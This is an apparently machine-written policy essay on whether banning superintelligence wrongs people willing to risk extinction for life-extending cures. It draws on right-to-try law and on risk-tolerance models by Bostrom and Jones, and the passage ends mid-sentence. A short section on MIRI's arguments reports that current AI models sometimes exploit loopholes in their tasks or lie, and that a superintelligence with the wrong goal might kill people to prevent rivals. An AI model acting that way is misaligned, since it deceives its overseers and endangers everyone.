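# Consent, risk tolerance and the case against banning AI that might extend life

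## The argument that people may gamble on AI for longer lives

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No one has built it yet, though several AI companies are trying. A growing number of researchers and politicians want governments to ban it because they think it could kill everyone. Some people whose main interest is medicine object to such a ban. They would accept a large chance of dying in return for a chance that superintelligence cures disease and slows ageing. They argue that they are risking their own lives and that a ban would deny them that choice.

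Life-extending AI here means superintelligence that people want because it might bring cures and longer lives. Narrow medical AI means AI built for limited biomedical tasks, such as drug design, without general abilities beyond the human level. The objection is about life-extending AI. Most people who want a ban do not oppose narrow medical AI.

### The hoped-for cures and the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this hope most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects superintelligence to speed up biology and medicine enormously. Doctors could regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, clear tumours without the side effects of chemotherapy, and return old people to youthful health. On that assumption, he calculates that people now alive could gain from the gamble even if the chance of catastrophe were very high.

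The best-known advocates of a ban agree with much of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Yet Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, accepts that science could eventually solve cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing, and that smarter-than-human AI could do so far faster. So the two camps mostly agree about what AI could do for medicine, but disagree about whether anyone could get the cures out of a system that nobody controls.

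The fear starts from how companies make these systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, until the system performs well. Engineers do not write the system's behaviour line by line, and no one can read a goal off those numbers or set one by hand. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal might kill people on purpose, to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that takes no account of their survival.

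Scher and colleagues add that developers have not yet solved easier versions of the problem. Users can still get current models to produce output that developers tried to prevent, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie. The harder failures may appear only once a system is so capable that no one can recover from them. These points make the danger plausible, but Scher and colleagues offer them as intuition, not a full defence, and no particular probability follows from them.

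The probabilities in circulation are personal judgements, though some come from people close to the work. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want from it. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reproduces a post in which Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority.

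Axios reports other estimates alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Elon Musk has put the chance as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same month, gave no number but expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people could die if that happens.

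These figures do not all measure the same thing. Strictly, extinction risk is the probability that an action leads to the death of every human being. Amodei's 25% covers a wider range of disasters. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, but it is a forecast for the decade, which might pass without superintelligence. Anyone weighing the gamble needs the risk if someone builds superintelligence, which is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within the decade and that no other kind of AI could kill everyone. A 10% chance of extinction over the decade then implies a 20% chance if someone builds it, since 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. A 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite asked about this conditional risk. Of the respondents, all from top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI could outperform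 humans at every task.

Some computer scientists reject the premise behind these numbers. Newport, for example, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, AI is both less dangerous and less likely to produce the cures people hope for.

### What a prohibition would forbid

A prohibition here means a legal ban or open-ended moratorium on building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global one. Their book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which states would neither develop superintelligence nor permit activities that materially advance toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

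Scher and colleagues drafted a closely related agreement, to be led by the United States and China. It would mainly limit the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Nobody could train a new system with more than 10^24 operations, and anything above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. States would also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. As a last resort, they could attack the facilities of anyone still trying to build it.

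The ban would last until developers could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. It remains a proposal. In 2025 they conceded that the political will for it did not exist, and they repeated this in the abstract when they published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026.

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. The ban would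 be permanent, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

A separate, temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The bill has not passed. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described its odds in the Republican-controlled Congress as long. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The next House may be friendlier, since Democrats won a majority in November. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Casar will again lead the party's large progressive caucus. Casar has talked of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which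 AI designs and builds better AI. Sanders was still pressing for the full ban and the pause in a Senate speech after the elections, which Giella (2026) covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

Most such proposals would leave narrow medical AI legal. The MIRI agreement's research restrictions explicitly permit applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, and its technical body may authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes. The American bill is less clear. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to help design chemical or biological weapons. That wording might cover a drug-design program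 that could equally well design a poison.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes a broader complaint. Another listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can do this. Read literally, the bill would outlaw general-purpose systems that medical researchers could be using now. That is a fair criticism of the drafting. It gives people who would accept the extinction risk for the possible benefits a reason to oppose this bill, but not yet a reason to oppose bans in general. A better-drafted ban could spare those systems and still stop superintelligence.

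### The argument in premises

The objection of the willing, written out, runs as follows.

1. A competent adult may accept a high risk of their own death for a chance of longer life.
2. Building superintelligence offers such a chance.
3. Prohibition removes it.
4. So prohibition wrongs the willing.

The argument from consent is about who gets to decide whether to take the gamble, so someone could accept it and still think the gamble foolish. It is often made alongside a different argument, Bostrom's, which is based on how long people now alive could expect to live.

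Premise 1 draws on familiar ideas about medical choice and is the least controversial of the three. Premise 2 requires only some chance of success, so a person who puts the risk of extinction at 50%, or even 90%, can still accept it. Yudkowsky effectively denies Premise 2 for superintelligence built in a hurry, writing that people who rush will get none of the benefits.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on the kind of ban and the person's age. Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice, because he wants superintelligence postponed until someone can build it safely, and because biomedical research and narrow medical AI would continue in the meantime. He also recommends brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine can revive the dead. A healthy 20-year-old may lose only part of the chance of a longer life if superintelligence is delayed by some decades. For an 80-year-old with heart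 failure, the same delay is nearly equivalent to a permanent ban, unless she has real confidence in brain preservation. Premise 3 is therefore true of some people willing to gamble and only partly true of others, which weakens the argument but does not refute it.

The larger problem is that premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion still false. Premise 1 is about a person's own death, while extinction risk is a risk of everyone's death. If a man may bet his own savings on a horse, it does not follow that the law wrongs him by forbidding him to bet his neighbours' savings too. The argument also needs the unstated premise that either the risk falls only on people who accept it or the others have no claim against bearing it.

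The first alternative is false if the estimates describe extinction risk, because a superintelligence that kills everyone also kills the people who would have turned the gamble down. Some people cannot take this risk without imposing it on everyone else. The treaty's drafters rely on this point when they insist that no one anywhere may create a superintelligence even once.

That leaves the second alternative, a moral claim that needs its own defence. People willing to take the gamble might argue that those who refuse it would share in any cures, that a majority might vote for it, or that a ban also leaves people to die who never agreed to the ban. Even if these arguments are good, none follows from a person's authority over their own life.

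### Liberties and claims

People use the word "right" for different things, including liberties and claims, and this hides part of the difficulty. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. Her liberty alone puts no duty on anyone else. A claim is a right that others act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way, and it always puts them under a duty to do so. A driver who finds the last free parking space on a public street has a liberty to park there, because she owes nobody a duty to leave it empty. She has no claim to the space, so another driver who reaches it first does her no wrong. Once she has parked, she does have a claim that other people leave her car alone.

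When the willing say that they have a right to life-extending AI, they might mean that they are at *liberty to build* it, or to help those who do. This is the most modest reading, and the unstated premise already settles whether they have this liberty. If the refusers have a claim against bearing the risk, the willing have a duty not to impose it, and so they have no such liberty.

The willing might instead be asserting a *claim not to be stopped*. Their conclusion that prohibition wrongs them requires at least this much, because governments often take away liberties without wronging anybody, as when a city turns a street into a bus lane. The willing have to show that the state may not take away this particular liberty. They would naturally appeal to premise 1, on the thought that decisions about one's own survival deserve special protection. But that protection doesn't extend to this decision,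 which covers the refusers' survival too.

On the most demanding reading, people willing to take the risk have a *claim that others build the AI for them*. Hardly anyone defends this outright, but the argument can drift toward it because most of these people cannot build it themselves. A patient with a failing heart depends on engineers at a handful of companies. If those engineers came to share Hubinger's estimate, found the risk intolerable and stopped work, she would lose the same chance that a ban removes. She could call this a wrong only if the engineers had owed her the work, and few people would say they did. So the loss of the chance cannot by itself be what makes a ban wrong. The objection has to be that a government came between a company willing to build and a person willing to take the risk, and it holds only if no one else's agreement was needed.

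## Medical autonomy and the right to try unapproved drugs

People willing to gamble on superintelligence can compare themselves to dying patients who want a drug that regulators have not yet approved. Those patients also accept a serious risk of death for an uncertain chance of more life, and in the United States they have won public sympathy and new laws. Of all the cases in medicine, this one is the most likely to support premise 1.

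### Refusing a treatment and obtaining one

The firmest right in medicine is a competent patient's right to refuse treatment, even if she will die without it. In *Cruzan* (1990) the US Supreme Court assumed that the Constitution protects a competent person's right to refuse medically supplied food and water. The right to refuse treatment grew out of the law of battery, under which a surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient much as an attacker would. The patient has a claim that other people leave her body alone, and she waives it by giving informed consent, which is a competent person's voluntary and specific permission, given with adequate knowledge of what they are permitting.

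A right to obtain treatment requires more of other people than a right to refuse it. Everyone can respect a refusal by doing nothing, but a patient who wants a drug needs a company to make it and a doctor to give it to her. She might have a right to be supplied with the drug, or only a right that the government not stop a willing company and doctor from supplying it. Most campaigners for access ask only for the second.

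The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) that anyone who accepts a patient's right to refuse treatment should also accept a right to try unapproved drugs. We let patients refuse treatment because it is their body, they know best what they care about, and they live or die with the result. These reasons apply equally to a patient who wants to take a drug. A woman with cancer may turn down chemotherapy that would probably save her, and her doctors must accept her decision. If she then asks for an unapproved drug that is less likely to kill her than refusing chemotherapy was, the law restricts her access to it. Flanigan would let regulators test drugs and publish their findings, but not forbid adults to take them.

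An essay in Cato Unbound, an online debate journal, makes the same case from history. In one 1960s study, almost 90% of oncologists said they routinely withheld cancer diagnoses from patients. Doctors have since abandoned that practice, and patients now decide about their own treatment in the clinic. But during the twentieth century, after a series of drug disasters, patients lost the freedom they once had to choose their own medicines.

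One reply is that the right to refuse treatment protects people from having things done to them, while access to drugs involves a trade in dangerous goods, which governments regulate all the time. The difference is real, and courts have relied on it, but it does little to answer Flanigan, because her argument is about who should judge a risk to the patient's body. It makes a good case that patients should not be stopped from trying unapproved drugs. The argument doesn't extend to risks to other people, and she doesn't think it does. In a 2014 article she defended compulsory vaccination, arguing that people who refuse vaccines endanger bystanders.

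### Self-defence against disease

American courts have considered in detail whether dying patients have a right to try unapproved drugs. Frank Burroughs founded the Abigail Alliance after his daughter Abigail died of cancer at 21, and the group sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human testing. Phase 1 tests it on 20 to 80 people, mainly to look for side effects and workable doses. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 on up to several thousand. The Alliance said that this took almost seven years on average, longer than its members had to live. It wanted terminally ill patients to be able to buy drugs that had passed Phase 1.

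In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Alliance. Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the majority, reasoned from *Cruzan* that if the Constitution protects a patient who hastens her death by refusing treatment, it must also protect one who risks her life on a drug that might prolong it. The right she described belonged only to competent, terminally ill adults who had no approved alternative and wanted a drug that had passed Phase 1. The FDA could restrict that right only by proving that its policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

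Rogers also relied on the legal doctrine of necessity, which allows people in mortal danger to do things that would otherwise be wrong, including some that harm other people's interests. An English court held in 1609 that passengers could lawfully throw someone else's goods overboard to save lives. But she noted that necessity does not justify taking an innocent life, as English judges held in 1884 in the case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food.

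The law professor Eugene Volokh thought the panel had missed a stronger argument. *Medical Self-Defense, Prohibited Experimental Therapies, and Payment for Organs* (Volokh, 2007) compares several people whose lives are in danger. Katherine may kill an intruder who is about to kill her, even if he is insane and therefore blameless. Alice, seven months pregnant, may have an abortion if the pregnancy threatens her life, although the fetus could survive outside the womb. (American constitutional law guaranteed this at the time; the Supreme Court overturned the underlying precedents in 2022.) Ellen has a terminal illness and wants a drug that has passed Phase 1 trials. The law lets Katherine and Alice kill to save themselves, but it doesn't let Ellen take the drug, even though she threatens nobody.

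Volokh's argument applies to people who face death or something nearly as bad, such as paralysis or dementia, and who have no satisfactory permitted treatment. He insists that it is not a general argument from autonomy, and it gives no one a right to take whatever they like. A small chance of success is enough, just as Katherine may fight back even if the intruder will probably overpower her.

Volokh is equally clear that the right does not cover injuring people who pose no threat. A starving man in a lifeboat may not kill and eat his fellow passengers, and Ellen may not steal the drug. Volokh says this limit makes no difference to patients like Ellen, who want to harm no one. But it matters a great deal to anyone who applies his argument to superintelligence, because the people who refuse the risk are not threatening anybody's life. The limit doesn't settle the matter, since exposing people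 to a chance of death is not the same as killing them, but the argument from self-defence doesn't justify exposing them to that risk either.

In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel by eight votes to two. Under Supreme Court precedent, a right that the Constitution does not mention is fundamental only if it is deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented on the panel, found no such roots. American governments had regulated drugs since colonial Virginia passed a law on dispensing them in 1736, and regulation increased as scientists learned more about the dangers. The Alliance pointed out that Congress did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. Griffith answered that speed limits are also recent, but that does not imply a right to drive at any speed.

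Griffith also rejected the idea that a drug is safe enough once it has passed Phase 1, because later trials look for harm as well as benefit. Pfizer had recently abandoned a heart drug, torcetrapib, because people taking it in a trial of more than 15,000 were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. He rejected the Alliance's self-defence argument too, since self-defence covers reasonable force against a danger, and he did not think that included taking an unproven and possibly unsafe drug. *Cruzan* drew on a tradition of protecting people from forced treatment, which in his view did not imply a right to buy a potentially fatal product. The court therefore asked only whether the FDA's policy had a rational basis, and found that it did. Patients who wanted a different balance could take their case to Congress.

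Rogers, now in dissent, accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake even if she cannot know whether the car will stop in time. Similarly, a dying patient with no other options needs the experimental drug to have any chance, though it may well fail. Some of the Alliance's members had died without drugs that the FDA later approved. Rogers thought the real dispute was over whether the patient and her doctor or the government should decide.

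Rogers has the better argument on this point. Griffith is more convincing about how little anyone knows after Phase 1, but that does not settle who should choose. Snead (2007), in *Unenumerated Rights and the Limits of Analogy*, agreed with the majority that the proposed right lacked the historical roots the Constitution requires, and found self-defence a poor analogy for medical self-help. But a right without those roots could still be one that legislators ought to respect. A post on Volokh's law blog, *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, argued that the majority had the law right but that, as a matter of policy, the terminally ill should be free to take whatever might save them.

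The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008, according to the docket on CertPool. Even if Rogers's view had prevailed, it would have given people willing to take the risk little basis for challenging a ban on superintelligence. She would have let the government restrict the right for a compelling reason, and the reasons at issue in her case were mostly about protecting patients from their own choices. A government that banned superintelligence to keep everyone else alive would have a far stronger reason.

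### What the Right to Try Act permits

Patients' advocates turned to legislators. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian organisation, led a campaign for state right-to-try laws, which allow seriously ill patients to seek drugs that regulators have not yet approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* describes the institute's aim as removing government from the individual's choice. A federal law followed in May 2018, Congress' *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018), which sets the conditions for access.

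The patient must have been diagnosed with a life-threatening disease or condition. She must have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a clinical trial of the drug she wants. A doctor in good standing must certify this, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so.

The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial and must not be approved for any use. The company must be actively developing it, and must either have applied for approval or be running a trial meant to prove that the drug works. Patients cannot get a drug through the Act if the FDA has placed it on clinical hold, which is an order that stops a trial, for example over safety.

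The Right to Try Act requires written informed consent from the patient, or from someone with legal authority to act for her, but doesn't specify what she has to be told. *Promoting Patient Interests in Implementing the Federal Right to Try Act* (Zettler and Sarpatwari, 2021) compares this with expanded access, the FDA's older route to unapproved drugs. Unlike the Act, expanded access requires permission from the FDA and from an institutional review board, a committee that oversees the ethics of research, and its rules specify what the consent must contain.

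Manufacturers and doctors can refuse to provide a drug under the Act, and patients cannot sue them for refusing. The Senate attached a statement that the Act does not "establish a positive right to any party or individual" and only expands patients' liberty in limited circumstances. The Act removes a legal barrier between a patient willing to take a drug and a company willing to provide it, but despite its name, it gives the patient no claim to the drug.

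Few companies have been willing to provide drugs under the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from the Act's passage to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the summary omits this number. In RAPS's *Right to Try One Year Later*, the Goldwater Institute said that it knew of patients whose treatment was not public and that only the government could provide a count. Even if each drug went to dozens of people, the total would be small for a country where hundreds of thousands die of cancer every year.

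Critics had predicted this, saying that the FDA was not the main obstacle. Jeffrey Singer, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute who supports wider access, concedes in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026) that they were right about the FDA. He explains that manufacturers worry about cost, lawsuits and how a bad outcome might affect approval. The Act limits the last two worries by shielding companies from most liability and generally barring the FDA from counting a right-to-try patient's death against the drug unless the information is critical to judging its safety. Even so, companies have mostly stayed away. Singer still doesn't want to force them to take part. In a separate Cato commentary, he writes that autonomy belongs to manufacturers and doctors as well as to patients.

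### From the dying to the healthy

Some states have gone further than Congress. In 2023 Montana dropped the requirement that a patient be terminally ill, and New Hampshire has also widened its law beyond the dying. In 2025 Montana created a licence for clinics to offer treatments that have passed only Phase 1. Campaigners for longer lives backed the change, hoping the clinics would serve healthy people who want to slow their ageing. These customers resemble the people who want life-extending AI much more than Ellen does, since many of those people are healthy and object to ageing itself.

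Supporters make Flanigan's argument that if adults own their bodies, they own them before they fall ill too, and that a treatment that prevents decline may be useless to someone who has to wait for a fatal diagnosis. Critics answer that a healthy person has much more to lose. If a drug has a one-in-ten chance of killing whoever takes it, a patient with six months left loses about 18 days on average, while a healthy person with 40 years left loses 4 years. Phase 1 trials also provide little evidence of whether a drug works, so a clinic could charge healthy customers for years without helping any of them.

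The critics' point is a good reason for caution, mainly on the customer's part. If healthy adults may climb Himalayan peaks, it is hard to see why they may not knowingly take a risky drug. Federal law is the more immediate limit on the state laws. Congress's exemption covers only patients with a life-threatening condition, and a state cannot waive the general federal ban on selling unapproved drugs across state lines. A healthy person in Montana may have the state's permission to take a drug that the manufacturer still cannot lawfully ship there.

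### Desperate patients and weakened trials

Another objection is that dying people are bad judges of their prospects. In the early 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues described what they called the therapeutic misconception. People who join a medical study often assume that the doctors have arranged everything for their benefit, when the study's purpose is to learn about the treatment. A right-to-try patient is not in a study, but she can easily make a similar mistake by supposing that a drug must be promising if a company is developing it and a doctor will prescribe it. The full court in *Abigail Alliance* cited figures indicating that only 5% of cancer drugs that entered human trials won approval.

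Patients' advocates reply that mistaken beliefs should be corrected with better information. Singer would have independent organisations assess experimental drugs and publish their findings, leaving the decision to the patient. A patient can also overrate a drug and still choose sensibly. A woman who believes a drug gives her a 30% chance, when the real figure is 5%, might still take it if she knew the truth, because her chance without it is close to zero. This reply works less well when experts do not know the odds either, as is often the case after Phase 1. Patients can then consent only by accepting that nobody knows the odds, which competent adults are also able to do.

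The objection about trials differs because it concerns harm to other people. Many trials give some patients a placebo. If sick people can buy the drug, fewer will enrol, and researchers may never find out whether it works, which would harm future patients. Volokh replies that the government should restrict access only as far as the trials need. If a study requires 200 patients and 10,000 want the drug, there is little reason to turn away all 10,000. Most patients can't get into a trial anyway. A review published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, repeats a claim that 40% of cancer patients try to join one and only 3% succeed.

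The federal Act largely avoids the problem by excluding anyone who could join a trial. Montana's clinics may find it harder to avoid, since a company that can sell a treatment after Phase 1 has less reason to pay for Phases 2 and 3. Volokh, one of the strongest defenders of a dying patient's right to try unapproved drugs, accepts that the government might have to limit that right to save many other lives, but asks that it do so as sparingly as possible. This matters for the argument about AI because he accepts limits even though the harm he has in mind is only a delay in finding out which drugs work.

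### The Act's conditions applied to superintelligence

The Act's conditions are a useful list of what legislators required before they let people take a risk like this, though Congress wrote the Act for drugs and no one claims that it covers AI.

| Condition for a right-to-try drug | Does superintelligence meet it? |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening diagnosis | For some of the willing |
| No approved treatment left, no trial to join | For some of the willing |
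| Certificate from a doctor whom the maker does not pay for it | No counterpart |
| Completed Phase 1 trial | No |
| Active development and no clinical hold | Yes now, but not under a prohibition |
| Written informed consent | The willing could give it, for themselves |
| No duty on anyone to supply | Yes |

Flanigan would give a healthy 30-year-old the same right as an 80-year-old with heart failure, even though only the 80-year-old might meet the conditions about diagnosis and remaining treatments. Her argument is strong enough that premise 1 should not depend on a diagnosis.

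The lack of a Phase 1 trial is a more serious problem. A drug company can give a new compound to 20 volunteers and stop if they fall ill, which limits the harm to them. Nobody can test a superintelligence this way, because the first real trial would include the whole population. Developers do test their current models, but those tests cannot replace a Phase 1 trial because, as Scher and colleagues warn, the worst failures may appear only in systems too capable for anyone to correct.

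Under the Act, a dying patient who is ready to accept any risk still can't have a drug whose trial the FDA has put on clinical hold. A ban on AI would be a similar but much broader restriction, because it would cover systems that no one has built yet, whereas the FDA halts a particular drug on evidence about that drug. People may reasonably object to that breadth, but they cannot cite the Act as a precedent for letting individual consent override a safety halt, because Congress did not allow that even for dying patients.

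Someone who wants life-extending AI has no counterpart to the independent doctor, who knows the patient and can tell her that a hope is unrealistic. She is also open to something close to the original therapeutic misconception. AI companies are building general systems for many purposes, most of them commercial, and have not designed the project around her illness, so she may overestimate how much of the risk is being run for her sake. This gives her a reason to think again, but it is not a reason to deny that the decision about her own life is hers. The condition about supply also applies here, since AI engineers are as free to refuse as drug companies are.

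The most important condition, that the danger must fall on the patient alone, does not appear in the Act, presumably because Congress took it for granted. If an experimental cancer drug is poisonous, it harms the person who took it. Some treatments also endanger bystanders, and these are subject to stricter rules. We can learn little about such cases from the right to try, because its supporters base their arguments on patients who risk only themselves.

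The medical analogy therefore solidly supports premise 1, even for people without a terminal diagnosis and even when the odds are poor or unknown. But the case for a right to try does not support the argument's unstated premise, which concerns people who have not accepted the risk. Singer objects that the present system depends on what risks regulators will tolerate, and he wants the final decision to rest with "the individuals who bear the risk". With a melanoma drug that is one patient, but with superintelligence it is everyone alive, including those who refuse the risk.

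## How much risk a person could reasonably accept

A competent adult may gamble with her own life, but one could still doubt that any sensible person would accept a 30% or 50% chance of dying from superintelligence. If no sensible person would, people who say they accept it have probably misunderstood what they are accepting, and premise 1 would give little support to their choice. The dispute is about risk tolerance, the highest probability of a bad outcome that a person would accept for a given benefit. Economists and philosophers who have tried to calculate it for superintelligence get answers from almost zero to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of extra years and extra wealth.

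### Breaking even on years of life

The 97% comes from Bostrom. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the current rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and that if it goes badly, everyone dies at once. At a yearly risk of 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average, because 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400. Remaining life expectancy with superintelligence is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This exceeds 40 years whenever x is below about 97%.

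At 97%, life expectancy merely breaks even. Bostrom does not recommend running such a risk, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. His general formula is that superintelligence raises a person's expected years, adjusted for quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. In the model, these chances stay constant throughout life, so a person whose yearly chance of dying is m can expect 1/m more years. Life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 more years therefore give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before superintelligence and q₁ after it. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, they cancel out and the formula gives 97% again.

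A person can reasonably accept a large risk without expecting to live 1,400 years. Suppose that ageing proves hard to treat and superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that someone with 40 years left would have 60. The most risk that person could reasonably accept is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The risk a person could reasonably accept for 20 extra years of life depends on how many years they have left. A man of about 80 might have 9 years left. Success would give him 29, so he breaks even at a risk of 1 − 9/29, or about 69%. A woman of about 20 might have 60 years left. Success would give her 80, so she breaks even at 1 − 60/80, or 25%. At a risk of 50%, the gamble raises his life expectancy from 9 years to 14.5 and cuts hers from 60 to 40. They can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the gamble without either being mistaken.

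Serious illness and poverty, like old age, raise risk tolerance because they leave a person with fewer years to lose. Although populations in poor countries are younger, Bostrom notes that their members have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Poor people may also have more to gain in quality of life. Someone with 40 years left who expects superintelligence to add 20 years and make life twice as good could reasonably accept a risk of up to 67%, compared with 33% if quality of life stayed the same.

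Bostrom makes the same argument about quality of life for the sick, but a study he cites for another purpose weakens it. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to have excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, which implies that they considered a year in their present condition at least eleven-twelfths as good as a healthy one. The people who made decisions on their behalf had expected them to give up more. If these patients are typical, illness raises tolerance for risk mainly by shortening life, and healthy people should be wary of assuming that the sick have little to lose.

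### Waiting for better odds

Bostrom's simple model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People might instead wait while researchers make it safer, although some of them would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. In his timing model, launching now is better than waiting if the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the limit for someone with 40 years left drops from 97% to about 19%. If she faced a 50% risk today, she would do best to wait about nine years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 19%. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the limit returns to 97%.

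The table applies Bostrom's formulas to three people, assuming that life is equally good before and after. The last column also assumes 1,400 years of life if all goes well.

| Years left without AI | Limit if success adds 20 years | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Limit for launching now if waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 69% | 99% | 51% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 19% |
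| 60 | 25% | 96% | 13% |

The very high limits are therefore an argument against giving up superintelligence permanently. They are a much weaker argument for launching it while safety research is still making progress. But the interests of old and young conflict over waiting too. At a 30% risk, the woman with 60 years left should want to wait about 8 years, and the man with 9 years left would probably be dead by then.

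### When extra years are worth less

So far each extra year has counted as much as the one before, which makes a 1,400-year life worth 35 times a 40-year one. Few people value extra years that way. As Bostrom says, hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails.

To allow for this, he uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling a person's remaining years then makes them worth about 1.67 times as much. If we apply this curve to his simple model, the 97% limit falls to 93%, and the 33% limit for a 20-year gain falls to 26%.

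Discounting has a larger effect. Some people care less about a year of their life the further off it is, and Bostrom's middle estimate of this discount rate is 3% a year. Adding that rate to both m₀ and m₁ cuts the 97% limit to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away. Including the curve as well lowers the limit to about 35%. A person need not discount her own future, but it is hardly irrational for a 30-year-old to care little about her nine-hundredth year. Even 35% is well above the 10% to 20% chance of extinction that Geoffrey Hinton gives.

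Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), asks how much risk that would justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year that people use it. Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worth the risk as long as this ratio is below ten. At ten, the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction equals the gain from 10% more consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money.

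How long people should accept the risk depends on their risk aversion, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative extinction risk has reached about one in three. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, having run a risk of 4%, and with γ at 3 the risk is 2%. These results assume a yearly extinction risk of 1%. If it is 2%, people should not start at all, even with logarithmic utility.

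Jones then considers a single, immediate extinction risk and lets AI lengthen lives as well. In this version people start with a 1% yearly chance of dying, and a successful AI may halve it. These are the highest risks worth taking:

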